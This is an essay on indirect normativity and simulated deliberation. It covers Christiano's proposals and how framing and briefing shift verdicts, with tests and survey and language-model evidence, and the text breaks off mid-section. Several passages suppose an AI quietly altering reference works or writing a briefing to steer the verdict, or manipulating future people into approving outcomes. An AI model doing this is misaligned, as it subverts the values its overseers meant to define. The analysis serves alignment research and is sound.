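# Testing whether the verdict of a simulated deliberation survives changes of framing and briefing

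## Defining values by what simulated people would conclude

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would endorse. The designer specifies a procedure whose outcome determines the goal, rather than writing the goal down directly. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of defining the goal as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. One family of these proposals relies on an idealized deliberation, a hypothetical process in which people with ample time, information and resources reach a conclusion that defines what is valuable.

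Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives an everyday example of the idea. Someone goes to fetch a friend some orange juice and finds only lemonade in the refrigerator. The friend would presumably want lemonade if they knew that, so the helper brings it. We can extrapolate what a person wants by imagining them with better information, as here, or with more time to consider moral arguments. An idealized deliberation imagines them with far more of both.

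The main reason to define an AI's goal by what simulated people would conclude is that writing the goal down directly looks worse. Nobody has a complete written account of what people value, and a capable optimizer with an incomplete one would pursue whatever it lists at the expense of whatever it omits. Builders could try to solve the open philosophical problems first and code in the answers. Wei Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* also describes a "black-box" approach, in which the AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to work on such problems, and the builders never need to understand what doing philosophy consists of. This suits anyone who expects powerful AI to arrive before philosophers agree, because simulated philosophers can take as long as they need. Paul Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, would consider going further, as he was not yet convinced that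 people can't also delegate decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, to an AI.

### The 2012 proposal

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned the general idea into something close to a program. It starts with a model of one person. This model can be the simplest program that fits a record of what the person did in response to what they saw and heard, so it need not copy a brain cell by cell. The definition then places the model in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing resources and lets it think for a very long time, using whatever tools and helpers it decides to build. The AI adopts whatever values the model finally settles on.

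The program can return a single number instead of a list of values, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. The deliberator has enough computing power to model the outside world, and so can make the number depend on what happens there.

Nobody ever runs this program. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay critical of the proposal, compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100, which specifies *n* exactly even though computing it is infeasible. The hope is that an AI can reason about the program's output without computing it, much as people can partly predict what a sensible person would conclude after long thought. For instance, the AI might infer quite early that the deliberator would want living people kept safe.

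As far as Christiano knew, the proposal was the first precise specification of a goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that an AI pursuing it without caveats would not obviously bring about something terrible. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

### The 2021 version

The 2012 version raises two worries. An AI could be very good at gaining power but poor at reasoning about such an abstract definition. The deliberator also lives in conditions unlike those of any actual person, which might lead to conclusions that actual people would reject. In an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) sketched a successor that stays closer to ordinary life. The report is mainly about how to train an AI that predicts what cameras will show so that it also honestly reports what it knows that the cameras miss. The new definition of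 value is one way people could use those honest answers.

It works by a chain of delegation. A person today considers the possible futures the AI is weighing and picks the person in them they would most like to delegate to, called H1. Usually H1 will be some version of themselves from tomorrow. H1 picks H2 in the same way, with the AI predicting what H1 would say, and the chain continues for a long time. The AI then chooses its action by predicting how much the last delegate, Hlimit, would like each option.

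Each judgment in the chain is local. Today's self needs no theory of the far future to choose between a version of tomorrow's self that has eaten and one that has missed a meal. Later delegates can take up harder questions. Deciding whether some alien form of life matters morally may require concepts that nobody has yet, and people have time to acquire them as the chain goes on.

The 2012 deliberator thinks in a hypothetical box, while the 2021 delegates live in futures that the AI could actually bring about, under its protection. This changes what could steer the result, from the starting information someone writes for the box to everything that happens to a person between one delegation and the next.

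Christiano and colleagues illustrated the danger with an advertisement. A person watches ten seconds of it, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years later, the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing in those five years of thinking looks wrong to the person, who could not have spotted the trick in advance.

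Their suggested remedy is to average over the worlds that looked equally good before the person saw the advertisement. At that point, the person had no strong preference among the many advertisements they might have seen. Almost all the copies of that person who saw a different one think the paperclip outcome is pretty bad, so averaging shows that the conclusion is odd without anyone having to spot the problem. This is an early method similar to the tests that follow, which vary the framing instead of the advertisement.

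The same authors give a counterexample to averaging. Suppose people can reason well only in a certain atmosphere, and most other mixtures of gases would slowly make them irrational. An average over many atmospheres would then favour the irrational conclusion. They therefore treat the average as a presumption that arguments can overcome, such as the argument that one situation most resembles the conditions to which humans are adapted. But they refuse to favour a situation merely because it would have come about if nobody had asked, since sophisticated adversaries may already have shaped it. Similarly, there is no special reason to treat the first existing wording of a question as neutral. The authors leave open how to make the averaging precise.

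### What someone must settle before the deliberation starts

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* mainly objects that such a definition moves ethical choices into the engineering, though it appears to avoid them. For example, hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to ground much of human empathy, which is a reason to keep it in. The modeller's decision depends on a view about what matters for moral reasoning, as do the choices of whom to simulate and for how long. The essay remarks that people have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years, but hardly anyone has strong intuitions about how long to run a simulation.

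Besides choosing the deliberators and their surroundings, whoever sets up a simulated deliberation must write the question and list the options (an option that nobody lists cannot win). They must also write and order the briefing, which is the starting information and arguments that the deliberators receive. Finally, they must choose a framing, which is the wording, order and emphasis in which the question and its options appear.

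Write the verdict, the answer or ranking that the deliberation returns, as

V(q, f, b, r)

where q is the question together with its options, f is the framing and b is the briefing, including the order of its documents. The last symbol, r, stands for the random run. It covers everything that can differ between two runs on identical text, such as who speaks first or which words a language model happens to produce. The deliberators, their environment and the running time have no symbol because they make up V itself: change the panel and V becomes a different function.

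For example, a simulated panel could rank three uses of a large resource consisting of a stretch of unoccupied wild land and the energy to develop it.

- A, more people: the land supports ten billion additional people through lives of eighty years.
- B, longer lives: ten billion people who already exist each gain eighty years.
- C, preserved nature: the land stays as it is, with species that live nowhere else.

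The briefing b contains all of these facts, and it stays the same throughout. A and B even come to the same total, 800 billion years of life. Only the framing changes. The first framing, f1, reads:

> A resource could give full lives to ten billion people who would otherwise never exist, or it could lengthen the lives of people already alive. It could also go unused.

The second, f2, reads:

> Everyone now alive can expect to die at around eighty, and this resource could double that. It is also the only home of many species. Another proposal would fill it with ten billion newcomers.

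Neither text contains a falsehood. Both are emphasis framings, which make some considerations more prominent than others, whereas equivalent framings differ only in wording or order. A panel could plausibly rank A, B, C under f1, which puts the people who might never exist first and doesn't mention the species. The same panel could plausibly rank B, C, A under f2, which puts the living first and calls the additional people "newcomers". These rankings are invented, but if they held, the change from f1 to f2 would have caused a reversal, which is a change of verdict that comes from the framing or the briefing. The reversal would be partial, because B stays ahead of C even though A drops from first place to last.

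### Why a sealed deliberation can still be steered

The obvious protection against tampering is a seal. If the AI's goal is to satisfy whatever the simulated people conclude, it has a reason to want them to conclude something easy. C might be very easy indeed, since it asks the AI to leave some land alone. So the designer arranges that the deliberation takes no input from the AI after it starts. (The seal can still give way from the inside. Deliberators with vast computing power may decide to simulate the AI, or to reason about what it would do with each possible answer, and their conclusions then depend on it again.)

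Even with a perfect seal, which lets only the question q, the framing f, the briefing b and the run r affect the verdict, the author still chooses f and b. The author's influence depends on how many different verdicts V can return, for a fixed question and run, across all the texts the author could have submitted. A better seal doesn't reduce that number. If V returns the same verdict for every text, the author has no influence over the result. Otherwise, the author can choose among the possible verdicts by choosing the text. Three options allow six strict rankings, so in the worst case the author can obtain any of the six.

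How much this matters depends on whether the designer can predict verdicts. Suppose that one framing in twenty, an invented figure, leads the panel to rank C first. A designer who writes one framing without considering the outcome gets that verdict 5% of the time. A designer who independently drafts sixty framings, predicts the verdict for each and submits a convenient one can get it with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The panel is no more biased in the second case than in the first, and the record of its deliberation would show no sign of the selection. Even when a designer writes a single framing in good faith, the verdict may depend on that framing, and nobody will know what verdicts other framings would have produced.

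The briefing's author may also be the agent that will optimize the result. A briefing on population, medicine and ecology at this scale would be long and technical, so the designers might well innocently ask an AI to write it. Or the definition might refer to something in the world, such as "the best reference works available when the deliberation begins", which the agent could quietly alter to its own advantage beforehand.

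Christiano and colleagues worry about a related problem, that an AI might find it much easier to manipulate future people into being pleased with an outcome than to gain resources for them. They propose having people in one possible future judge a different one, so that pleasing a future's inhabitants does not raise its score. But the judges learn about the other future by questioning the AI. Even if every answer is honest, which the rest of the report tries to ensure, the answers could still put different true facts first, as the two true framings of the land question do.

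A serious reply to all of this is to let the deliberation run longer. If people with centuries to think would reach the same verdict from any reasonable starting text, it no longer matters who wrote f and b. Christiano's approach is to let reflection continue until it can be expected to have converged adequately. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes how that could happen by comparing the right answer to a bright beacon on a high hill, which a traveller who had stopped on a lower hill might notice and move towards. The essay treats this as possible but too uncertain to bet the future of sentient life on. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has likewise stressed that where idealized reflection ends may depend on the path it takes.

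The essay prefers Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a more democratic relative of the 2012 proposal. It looks for what humanity's extrapolated wishes have in common. But simulating more people doesn't guarantee that the verdict would survive a change of framing or briefing, because a simulated population also needs a question and some starting information, and a shared briefing can push everyone in the same direction.

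### A clause in the definition, or an audit of a proxy

One can at least test for convergence, or demand it. Let F be the framing pool, the set of framings (with any weights on them) under which someone tests a verdict. A verdict has invariance if it stays the same across the whole pool. This condition has two different uses, which are easy to confuse.

In the first use, invariance is a clause in the definition of value. An option's value is whatever V(q, f, b, r) returns, provided that it returns the same thing for every f in F. As in the 2012 proposal, nobody runs the simulation. The AI has to reason about what the deliberators would conclude under every framing in F, including framings that no one will ever write out. F can therefore be enormous without adding computing time, but the designer has to specify it exactly in advance, and no experiment will reveal a mistake. The AI also has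 to be able to answer the counterfactual questions. Christiano and colleagues, whose averaging over advertisements is a clause of this type, say it is very unclear whether people can put such questions to an AI, even one that honestly reports what it knows.

In the second use, invariance is a way to audit a proxy simulation, a deliberation that someone can run today, usually with language models in the role of the people. The auditor runs the panel under f1 and again under f2, then compares the rankings. Since r varies too, one run of each proves little, because a panel that gives different rankings for identical text will look sensitive to framing when it is merely noisy. The auditor has to repeat each combination many times and compare how often each ranking comes up. With twenty framings, five briefings and thirty runs of each pair, a single question requires 3,000 deliberations.

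Unlike a clause, an audit yields data, but only about the proxy. Applying the result to the idealized deliberation takes an argument, because the proxy could overstate or understate the effect of framing. People with centuries to deliberate might notice that "newcomers" is a loaded word and discount it, even if it reverses the verdict in the proxy. But a small early influence might also determine which books they read first and which helpers they build, and its effect could then grow beyond what a short simulation shows.

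Designers have three main safeguards, and each can take either form. They can repeat the deliberation under many framings, drawn at random or written by someone trying to overturn the verdict. They can let parties who want opposite verdicts write the briefings, so that each side has a reason to supply what the other would leave out. Or they can treat a verdict that changes with the framing as undefined, so the procedure gives no answer to that question and the agent falls back on a default. For the invented rankings above, the strictest version of this last rule would discard the whole ranking of A, B and C, while a more lenient version would keep only the judgment that B ranks ahead of C, because it survived both framings.

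## Which changes of presentation should leave a verdict unchanged

All three safeguards require first deciding which changes of text a verdict should survive. It shouldn't survive every change, because then it wouldn't depend on the facts.

A tester could change what the panel reads about the land question in three ways. The mildest is to substitute an equivalent framing, such as listing the options as C, B, A, or replacing "ten billion people who already exist each gain eighty years" with "each of the ten billion people now alive lives eighty years longer". Anyone who understood the original sentence would seem to learn nothing from the replacement.

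The emphasis framings f1 and f2, with their "newcomers" and missing species, differ by more than that. Such framings are common in political argument. In a classic experiment described in an EBSCO reference article, two groups read news stories about an upcoming Ku Klux Klan rally, one about public safety and the other about free speech. Both groups then said whether the rally should go ahead.

Finally, the tester can change the facts. Suppose a second briefing gives the additional people lives of eighty days instead of eighty years. The total for option A falls from 800 billion years of life to about 2.2 billion, and all of those people die as babies. A panel that ranked A first should change its verdict.

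### Extensionality

The standard reason for ignoring a change of wording comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981), he described what logicians call extensionality as a fundamental element of rationality. Extensionality means that a person's choice depends on the options open to them, however those options are described. Arrow gave the example of a shopper whose income doubles on the same day that all prices double. The numbers change, but the shopper can afford exactly the same goods as before, so economists assume that they will buy the same goods.

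Five years later, Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* called this requirement invariance. If a decision maker would agree on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, both should lead to the same choice, even without that reflection. For a simulated panel, V(q, f, b, r) and V(q, f′, b, r) should therefore match whenever f and f′ are equivalent.

People who violate invariance can end up worse off by their own standards. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices together. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is a larger win and a smaller loss at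 the same odds. When people saw the combined gambles side by side, they always chose the better one.

The requirement clearly covers equivalent framings. Arrow, like Tversky and Kahneman, discusses a study of cancer treatments in which the share of physicians choosing surgery fell from 84% to 50% when the statistics gave death rates instead of survival rates. Subtracting either set of figures from 100 gives the other. The requirement clearly doesn't cover changes of fact, since a choice between different outcomes is a different choice.

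Emphasis framings are harder to classify. Arrow's wording seems to cover them, because the panel has the same three options under f1 and f2, and the same briefing about each. Tversky and Kahneman's wording covers them only if the panellists would agree that f1 and f2 present the same problem. Some might disagree, because under f1 they had barely thought about the species.

### Full information doesn't select a presentation

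If the facts had one correct presentation, a designer could use it and ignore the rest. Philosophers have had trouble identifying such a presentation for full-information accounts of the good, which say roughly that what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew everything relevant. In Peter Railton's version, quoted in Loeb (1995), the person considers their situation while "fully and vividly informed" and free of cognitive error. An idealized deliberation is similar, but it replaces the single well-informed person with a panel.

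Richard Brandt defines "good" as what someone would desire after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the available information that could affect their desires. This information comes from the science of their day, publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic.

Velleman objects that people can represent the same facts in many ways, and that these representations motivate them differently. For example, someone trying to picture ten billion additional lives might imagine one child's first day at school, or a crowd that fills a valley to the horizon. Both images are vivid and neither is false, but the first would probably make option A more attractive. Repetition doesn't help, because it could strengthen whichever image the person started with. "Fully informed"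 therefore doesn't describe a single state of mind, and what counts as good could depend on a choice of representation that the definition leaves open.

Having the panellist go through all the representations might not fix this, because they would have to read them in some order, and the early ones could change how they interpret the later ones. A panellist who spends the first year studying the endangered species may come to see the population figures as a threat, whereas starting with the figures may lead them to see the species as an obstacle. Wiping the panellist's memory between documents would remove the effect of order, but it would also prevent them from comparing the documents.

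Connie Rosati's criticism concerns the perspective that such comparisons require. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in every point of view we would have in the different lives we might lead. Norlin's (1995) review explains the problem by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice of life. Picking liquorice over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness" means deciding which sensibilities to develop. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only by already being a certain sort of person, and an adviser who could appreciate both might have no personality on which to base a preference. David Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), makes the related point that the limitations these accounts remove help give us our capacity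 to value things at all.

Norlin doesn't think Rosati shows that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to accounts on which the person knows everything about their options, so a philosopher could avoid them by requiring only that the person know everything they are capable of knowing. This seems a fair reply to Rosati, but it makes matters worse for the designer of a deliberation. Panellists with limited capacity can't take in everything, so somebody has to decide what they read and in what form.

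Tversky and Kahneman considered converting every version of a problem into one standard form before anybody evaluates it. If every reader of the cancer statistics turned them into survival rates, the original wording would no longer matter. But the readers would be just as consistent if they all used death rates, and more of them would then choose radiation. A standard form therefore makes the verdict invariant, but whoever picks the form gains the influence that the author of the original wording had.

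### Whether a framing can supply a reason

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Rational Framing Effects* (2022) that some changes of preference between framings are reasonable. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people. He also prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act, so his preferences are nearly circular. Bermúdez calls them quasi-cyclical and doesn't think they have to be a mistake, because each description draws attention to a real reason that the other leaves out.

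The invented rankings of the land follow the same pattern. Under f1, the panel prefers giving full lives to ten billion people over leaving the land unused, but under f2 it prefers leaving the land alone over filling it with newcomers.

But if Agamemnon knows that both descriptions fit one outcome, he can presumably think about that outcome neutrally, as an act that would both obey the goddess and kill his daughter. *Frames trade offs and perspectives* (2022), a commentary on Bermúdez's article, supports this reply by arguing on economic grounds that Bermúdez conflates preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon values one aspect of the sacrifice and hates another, so he has to trade them off, much as people do when they want a bigger flat and a lower rent. His preferences aren't circular, because he was never ranking three separate outcomes. The commentary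 does allow that a framing can change how someone perceives an aspect when its effects don't break down neatly into parts.

Other commentators go further than Bermúdez. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, suggests that even in many of the classic experiments, people who change their judgments may be responding to moral reasons. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, question the requirement itself because it presupposes complete preferences, meaning that a person either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If a panel has no settled view on whether creating new lives matters more than extending existing ones, different framings could lead it to opposite verdicts without either being an error. That would be a reason to treat the verdict as undefined rather than look for the correct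 framing.

The reply to Bermúdez seems stronger for an idealized panel than for Agamemnon, since the panellists have time to consider the land under every available description. If they have read only f1, they may learn a reason from f2. If they have studied both and their ranking still depends on which one they read last, it's hard to see what reason they could be responding to. So a tester who finds a reversal between emphasis framings should first give the panel both, and count a failure only if the ranking still depends on wording or order. Velleman's point limits what this can achieve, because even someone trying to think neutrally has to use some words or images.

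### A panel that always gives the same answer

A panel's verdict may stay the same across equivalent framings because the panel understands the question or because it always answers "A". The tester can catch a panel that merely picks the letter A by shuffling the labels. But a panel that always ranks more people first, whatever the letters, will pass every invariance test. So will a panel that ranks the options at random, if the tester compares how often each ranking comes up, because all six rankings will appear about equally often under every framing.

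The obvious remedy is to test for responsiveness as well, so that the verdict must stay the same under equivalent framings but change when a decisive fact changes.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used both kinds of check, adapting behavioural testing from software engineering to programs that process language. The tester chooses inputs and checks the outputs without examining how the program works inside. In an invariance test, the tester changes something that shouldn't affect the output. For example, a program that judges whether a message to an airline is positive or negative should give the same answer if the message names a different city. In a directional test, the tester adds something with a predictable effect. If an insult to the airline is added to the end of the message, the program shouldn't judge it more positive.

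For the land question, let p(f, b) be the share of runs in which the panel ranks A first under framing f and briefing b. Let f′ be an equivalent framing, and let b* be the briefing in which the additional people live for only eighty days. The paired test then has two conditions:

|p(f, b) − p(f′, b)| ≤ ε

p(f, b) − p(f, b*) ≥ δ

Here ε is the largest difference between equivalent framings that the tester will tolerate, and δ is the smallest drop that counts as a proper response to the new fact. The invented figures below show how four panels might perform.

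| Panel | A first, original text | A first, equivalent framing | A first, eighty-day lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ranks A first | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ranks at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Reads the facts but is swayed by wording | 85% | 20% | 5% |
| Reads the facts and ignores wording | 60% | 60% | 0% |

The first two panels pass on invariance and fail on responsiveness. The third does the opposite, and only the fourth passes both.

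The smaller the tester makes ε, the more runs the test needs. With thirty runs of each text, a panel whose true share is 60% under both framings would show a gap of about 25 percentage points or more by chance roughly one time in twenty.

The decisive fact must also count against an option that the panel favours. If a panel always ranks C first, shortening the lives in A can't reveal the problem, because A was never ranked first anyway. The tester needs a fact that undermines C, such as a survey finding that the species have already died out and the land is bare rock. To cover every panel, the tester needs at least one such fact for each option.

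Finally, the tester has to know which way the verdict should go, and that requires a value judgment. Almost everyone would agree that eighty-day lives are a poor substitute for eighty-year ones. It's much less clear how far A should fall if the lives shrink from eighty years to sixty. The responsiveness check therefore works best on facts whose effect on the verdict is obvious, but passing it then shows little more than that the panel read the briefing and can act on it.

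### Who certifies that two texts are equivalent

Both halves of the test require someone to judge which texts are equivalent. A computer can do this for some changes, such as shuffling the order of the options or replacing "90 of 100 live" with "10 of 100 die". But even these changes can affect what a reader understands. A reader could take "90 live" to mean that at least 90 do, which allows for fewer than ten deaths, and "10 die" to mean that at least ten do, which allows for more. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that Bermúdez hardly discusses the assumption that experimental framings are equivalent, which is sometimes false.

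*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the order of two nouns changed readers' judgments. People read about a study in which girls and boys had done equally well on maths tests. Some read that girls do just as well as boys, and others that boys do just as well as girls. Readers tended to credit the group named second, which served as the standard of comparison, with more natural ability. The effect disappeared when the sentence said that girls and boys do equally well.

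These readers may have been reasoning sensibly. *Even simple framing effects are rational* (2022) attributes many framing effects to ordinary principles for working out what a speaker means. People usually have reasons for their choice of words, so the choice is itself evidence. Similarly, if a list begins with C, a panel might infer that the author regards leaving the land alone as the normal course. Telling the panel that a computer had shuffled the list would remove the basis for that inference, though the order could still influence the panel in other ways.

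Longer texts are harder to certify as equivalent. Suppose one briefing on the land says that A provides ten billion lives of eighty years, and another adds that this comes to 800 billion years of life. A reader could work out the added figure from the first briefing, but stating it encourages the panel to compare totals, which is a contested way of comparing new people with existing ones. By that measure, A and B are equal. Someone who thinks totals are what matters would probably call the briefings equivalent, while someone who thinks existing people come first might call the second one slanted.

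Under Tversky and Kahneman's definition, two descriptions are equivalent if the decision maker would accept on reflection that they are. A psychologist studying a person's hasty choice can apply this by then asking for their considered opinion, but a simulated deliberation tests the considered opinion itself. Asking the panel "Are these two briefings equivalent?" poses another question q, which needs its own framing and briefing, and the panel's answer may depend on them. Checking those texts in the same way would take a further question, and so on without end.

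Even if the panel always gave the same answer, it would be deciding which changes count in a test of its own verdicts. If "newcomers" had swayed it, it could say the word conveys something important, so f1 and f2 aren't equivalent and its reversal doesn't count. If it cared only about totals, it could approve the two briefings on the land as equivalent, rank the options identically under both and pass. A different panel could certify equivalence instead, but if both run on the same language model, they are likely to overlook the same differences.

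## How far framing moves the verdicts of people and language models

A tester who sets the tolerance ε needs to know roughly how much verdicts usually differ between equivalent framings. The safeguards would hardly be worth the effort if wording and order rarely shifted verdicts by more than a point or two. Nobody has measured the effect in an idealized deliberation, so the evidence comes from surveys, short experiments and language models.

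### American and Communist reporters

In 1950, the survey researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published what became a standard example of a question-order effect. Interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters from abroad come in and send home the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country such as Russia should let American reporters do the same. Only 36% of the group asked about Communist reporters first would admit them, compared with 73% of the group asked about them second.

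Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment about thirty years later. Smith breaks down their results in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, and the later figures in this table follow from his counts of respondents.

| Survey and order | Would allow Communist reporters | Would allow American reporters |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 report, Communist question first | 36% | 66% |
| 1950 report, American question first | 73% | 90% |
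| Later survey, Communist question first | 57% | 66% |
| Later survey, American question first | 76% | 83% |

(The headings in Smith's own table seem to have the two orders swapped, since they contradict his description of the result.)

The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. Most people readily say that American reporters should be free to work in Russia, and then find it awkward to refuse Communist reporters the same freedom. People who have just refused it to Communist reporters find it awkward to demand it for Americans.

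In the later survey, both groups gave fairly similar answers to the two questions, but they reached different views. Respondents asked about American reporters first were more permissive on both questions than those asked about Communist reporters first. Respondents seem to have carried their first answer over to the second question. The experiment doesn't show what they would have said if they could have revised their first answer, as a deliberating panel could.

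The order of the questions did not affect everyone. Nearly everyone who would admit Communist reporters would also send American ones, whichever question came first. Among those who would keep Communist reporters out, 40% supported access for Americans when that question came first and 22% when it came second. Smith points out that this comparison is a little unfair because the order also changes who ends up in each group.

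The reporter questions probably overstate the typical effect. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) uses them to illustrate what is probably the strongest kind of order effect, in which the first question brings up a norm that constrains the answer to the second. A more recent survey of 900 American adults, described by The Journalist's Resource, found a smaller effect. In that survey, 86% agreed that it is sometimes acceptable for a parent to spank a child, but the figure fell to 70% among people who had first answered a question about a man hitting a woman.

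The size of these effects also depends on who is asked. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2020) tested an evenhandedness effect and one other order effect on 25,640 people in twelve countries. Both appeared wherever the conditions the researchers thought necessary were met, and the strength of the evenhandedness effect varied with national culture. Education did not change either effect. Wording effects can be more local. According to the University of Mannheim's *New publication* page, adding the word "freedom" to a question about speeches against religion still raises approval in the United States, but did so in only some of ten other countries.

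Smith also looked at whose answers changed most. In one survey, people rated their confidence in major companies either before or after responding to six gloomy statements, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. Among people who agreed with exactly three of the statements, 33% expressed a great deal of confidence when they rated the companies first, but only 10% did when they responded to the statements first. Among people who agreed with none, the share rose from 40% to about 52% when the statements came first. Each subgroup contained fewer than a hundred people, so the exact figures are imprecise. Smith suspected that many of the people who agreed with three statements had no settled opinion, though he found little direct evidence of this.

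If he's right, framing matters most on questions where people's views are weakest, and a designer is likely to send many such questions to an idealized deliberation. The opposite movements can also hide part of the effect in an overall percentage. If a new framing led ten panellists to start ranking option A first and ten others to stop, the share ranking A first wouldn't change, even though twenty panellists had changed their minds.

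### Whether expertise and reflection help

Survey respondents answer within seconds, often about things they have hardly considered. But a 2012 study by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of hypothetical cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgments about as much as it affected the judgments of two comparison groups. The cases came in pairs and concerned distinctions that philosophers have discussed for decades, such as the one between harm that someone intends as a means and harm that they merely foresee.

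After judging the cases, the philosophers also said whether they accepted the moral principles that the cases are supposed to illustrate, and their answers depended substantially on which cases they had seen first. This is evidence against the expectation that reflection removes the influence of a starting text. People normally derive principles from their judgments when they reflect on morality, and here that step carried the order effect into a principle that could then govern many other cases.

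In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to encourage reflection. The cases included versions of the trolley problem, which asks when it is permissible to kill one person to save several, and a choice between public health programmes whose results were described either as lives saved or as deaths. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. The delay didn't reduce the effects of order or framing. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion on it.

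The delay's failure to remove the effect is weak evidence about long deliberation, because a pause in a questionnaire is very different from a year of study. The result for the experts seems more important. Some of them had presumably thought about these cases on and off for years, and they still gave different answers depending on how the cases were presented. A quick answer to a questionnaire may not express what an expert would conclude after working on the problem, but someone would still have to show that this work removes the effect. The effect remained even among experts who said they already had a stable opinion.

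### Conversation with people who read something else

Panel members also talk to each other, and conversation might reduce framing effects where private reflection does not. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this in an experiment on campaign finance reform, published in 2003. Participants read one of two versions of an article about proposals to limit the role of money in American elections. One version emphasized free speech, which the limits might restrict, and the other emphasized the influence of special interests, which they might reduce. These were emphasis framings, like the two descriptions of the land. Some participants then gave their opinions without discussion. Others first talked in small groups, in which either everyone had read the same version or some had read each.

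The article influenced people in the same-article groups just as it influenced people who had no discussion. The effect disappeared in the mixed groups. Discussion alone was therefore not enough to remove the effect. People seem to have needed to hear the considerations that their own article had played down, which happened only if someone else in the group had read about them.

Druckman followed this in 2004 with an experiment on equivalent framings, such as describing the same outcome in terms of gains or losses. Discussion in groups that mixed the two wordings again greatly reduced the effect. This extends the earlier result rather than replicating it exactly, since the problems and the type of framing were different. (Experiments that give the same person two competing frames are a separate matter, and bear more directly on briefings by opposing parties.)

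The comparison suggests a problem for the simulated deliberation V(q, f, b, r), because its panellists all read the same f and the same b, like the groups in which everyone had read the same article. A designer could recruit a panel diverse in age, nationality and politics and still give every panellist the version that calls the additional people "newcomers". Differences in background might lead some panellists to supply the missing considerations themselves, but Druckman and Nelson's same-article groups evidently didn't do so often enough to matter.

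### One question put to 82 models

Some language models respond to framing far more strongly than the people in these experiments did. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from eleven families a voting game in which anyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B survive only if enough others also choose B.

In the first prompt, choosing A means survival, and choosing B means death if fewer than half of people choose B. In the second, if a majority chooses A, those who chose B will die, and if a majority chooses B, everyone will survive. The second prompt doesn't mention that choosing A guarantees survival. Each model answered each prompt twenty times, with a single letter and no discussion. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first prompt and 68.8% of answers to the second.

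Wang and Zhang call the two prompts logically equivalent, which is true except when the vote is tied. Under the first prompt, people who choose B survive if exactly half of the voters choose it. The second prompt doesn't cover a tie, and Wang and Zhang's check of the equivalence assumes that everyone survives a tie. A tie is so unlikely in a vote of all humanity that this omission can hardly explain a difference of 64.5 percentage points.

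A more important difference is that each prompt states a fact that the other only implies. Only the second states that everybody survives if B gets enough votes, and only the first states that A is always safe. Since the models could answer only with a letter, any that didn't reason privately first had no chance to work out the implied fact. The prompts are therefore closer to emphasis framings than to a simple change of wording.

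A careful player might also respond to the difference because choosing B is less dangerous if other people are likely to choose it, and a prompt that draws attention to everyone surviving probably makes them more likely to do so. If the player assumes that everyone has read the same text, the text is evidence about how they will vote. This reasoning doesn't apply to the land question, because whether ten billion new lives are better than ten billion longer ones doesn't depend on how many panellists think so.

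The families differed widely. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%. These results come from one pair of prompts, and repeating them twenty times doesn't show how the models would respond to another pair. The experiment shows how far a change of emphasis can move a model answering alone, but it didn't test whether deliberation would reduce the difference.

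### Moral advice over several turns

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested something closer to a deliberation. They simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked one of four models for advice about a moral dilemma. The user followed a script, and the model replied freely. Each of the 200 dilemmas came with one reason for an action and one against it. The user gave these reasons in either order, in one message or two. At the end, the user asked what to do, and another model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

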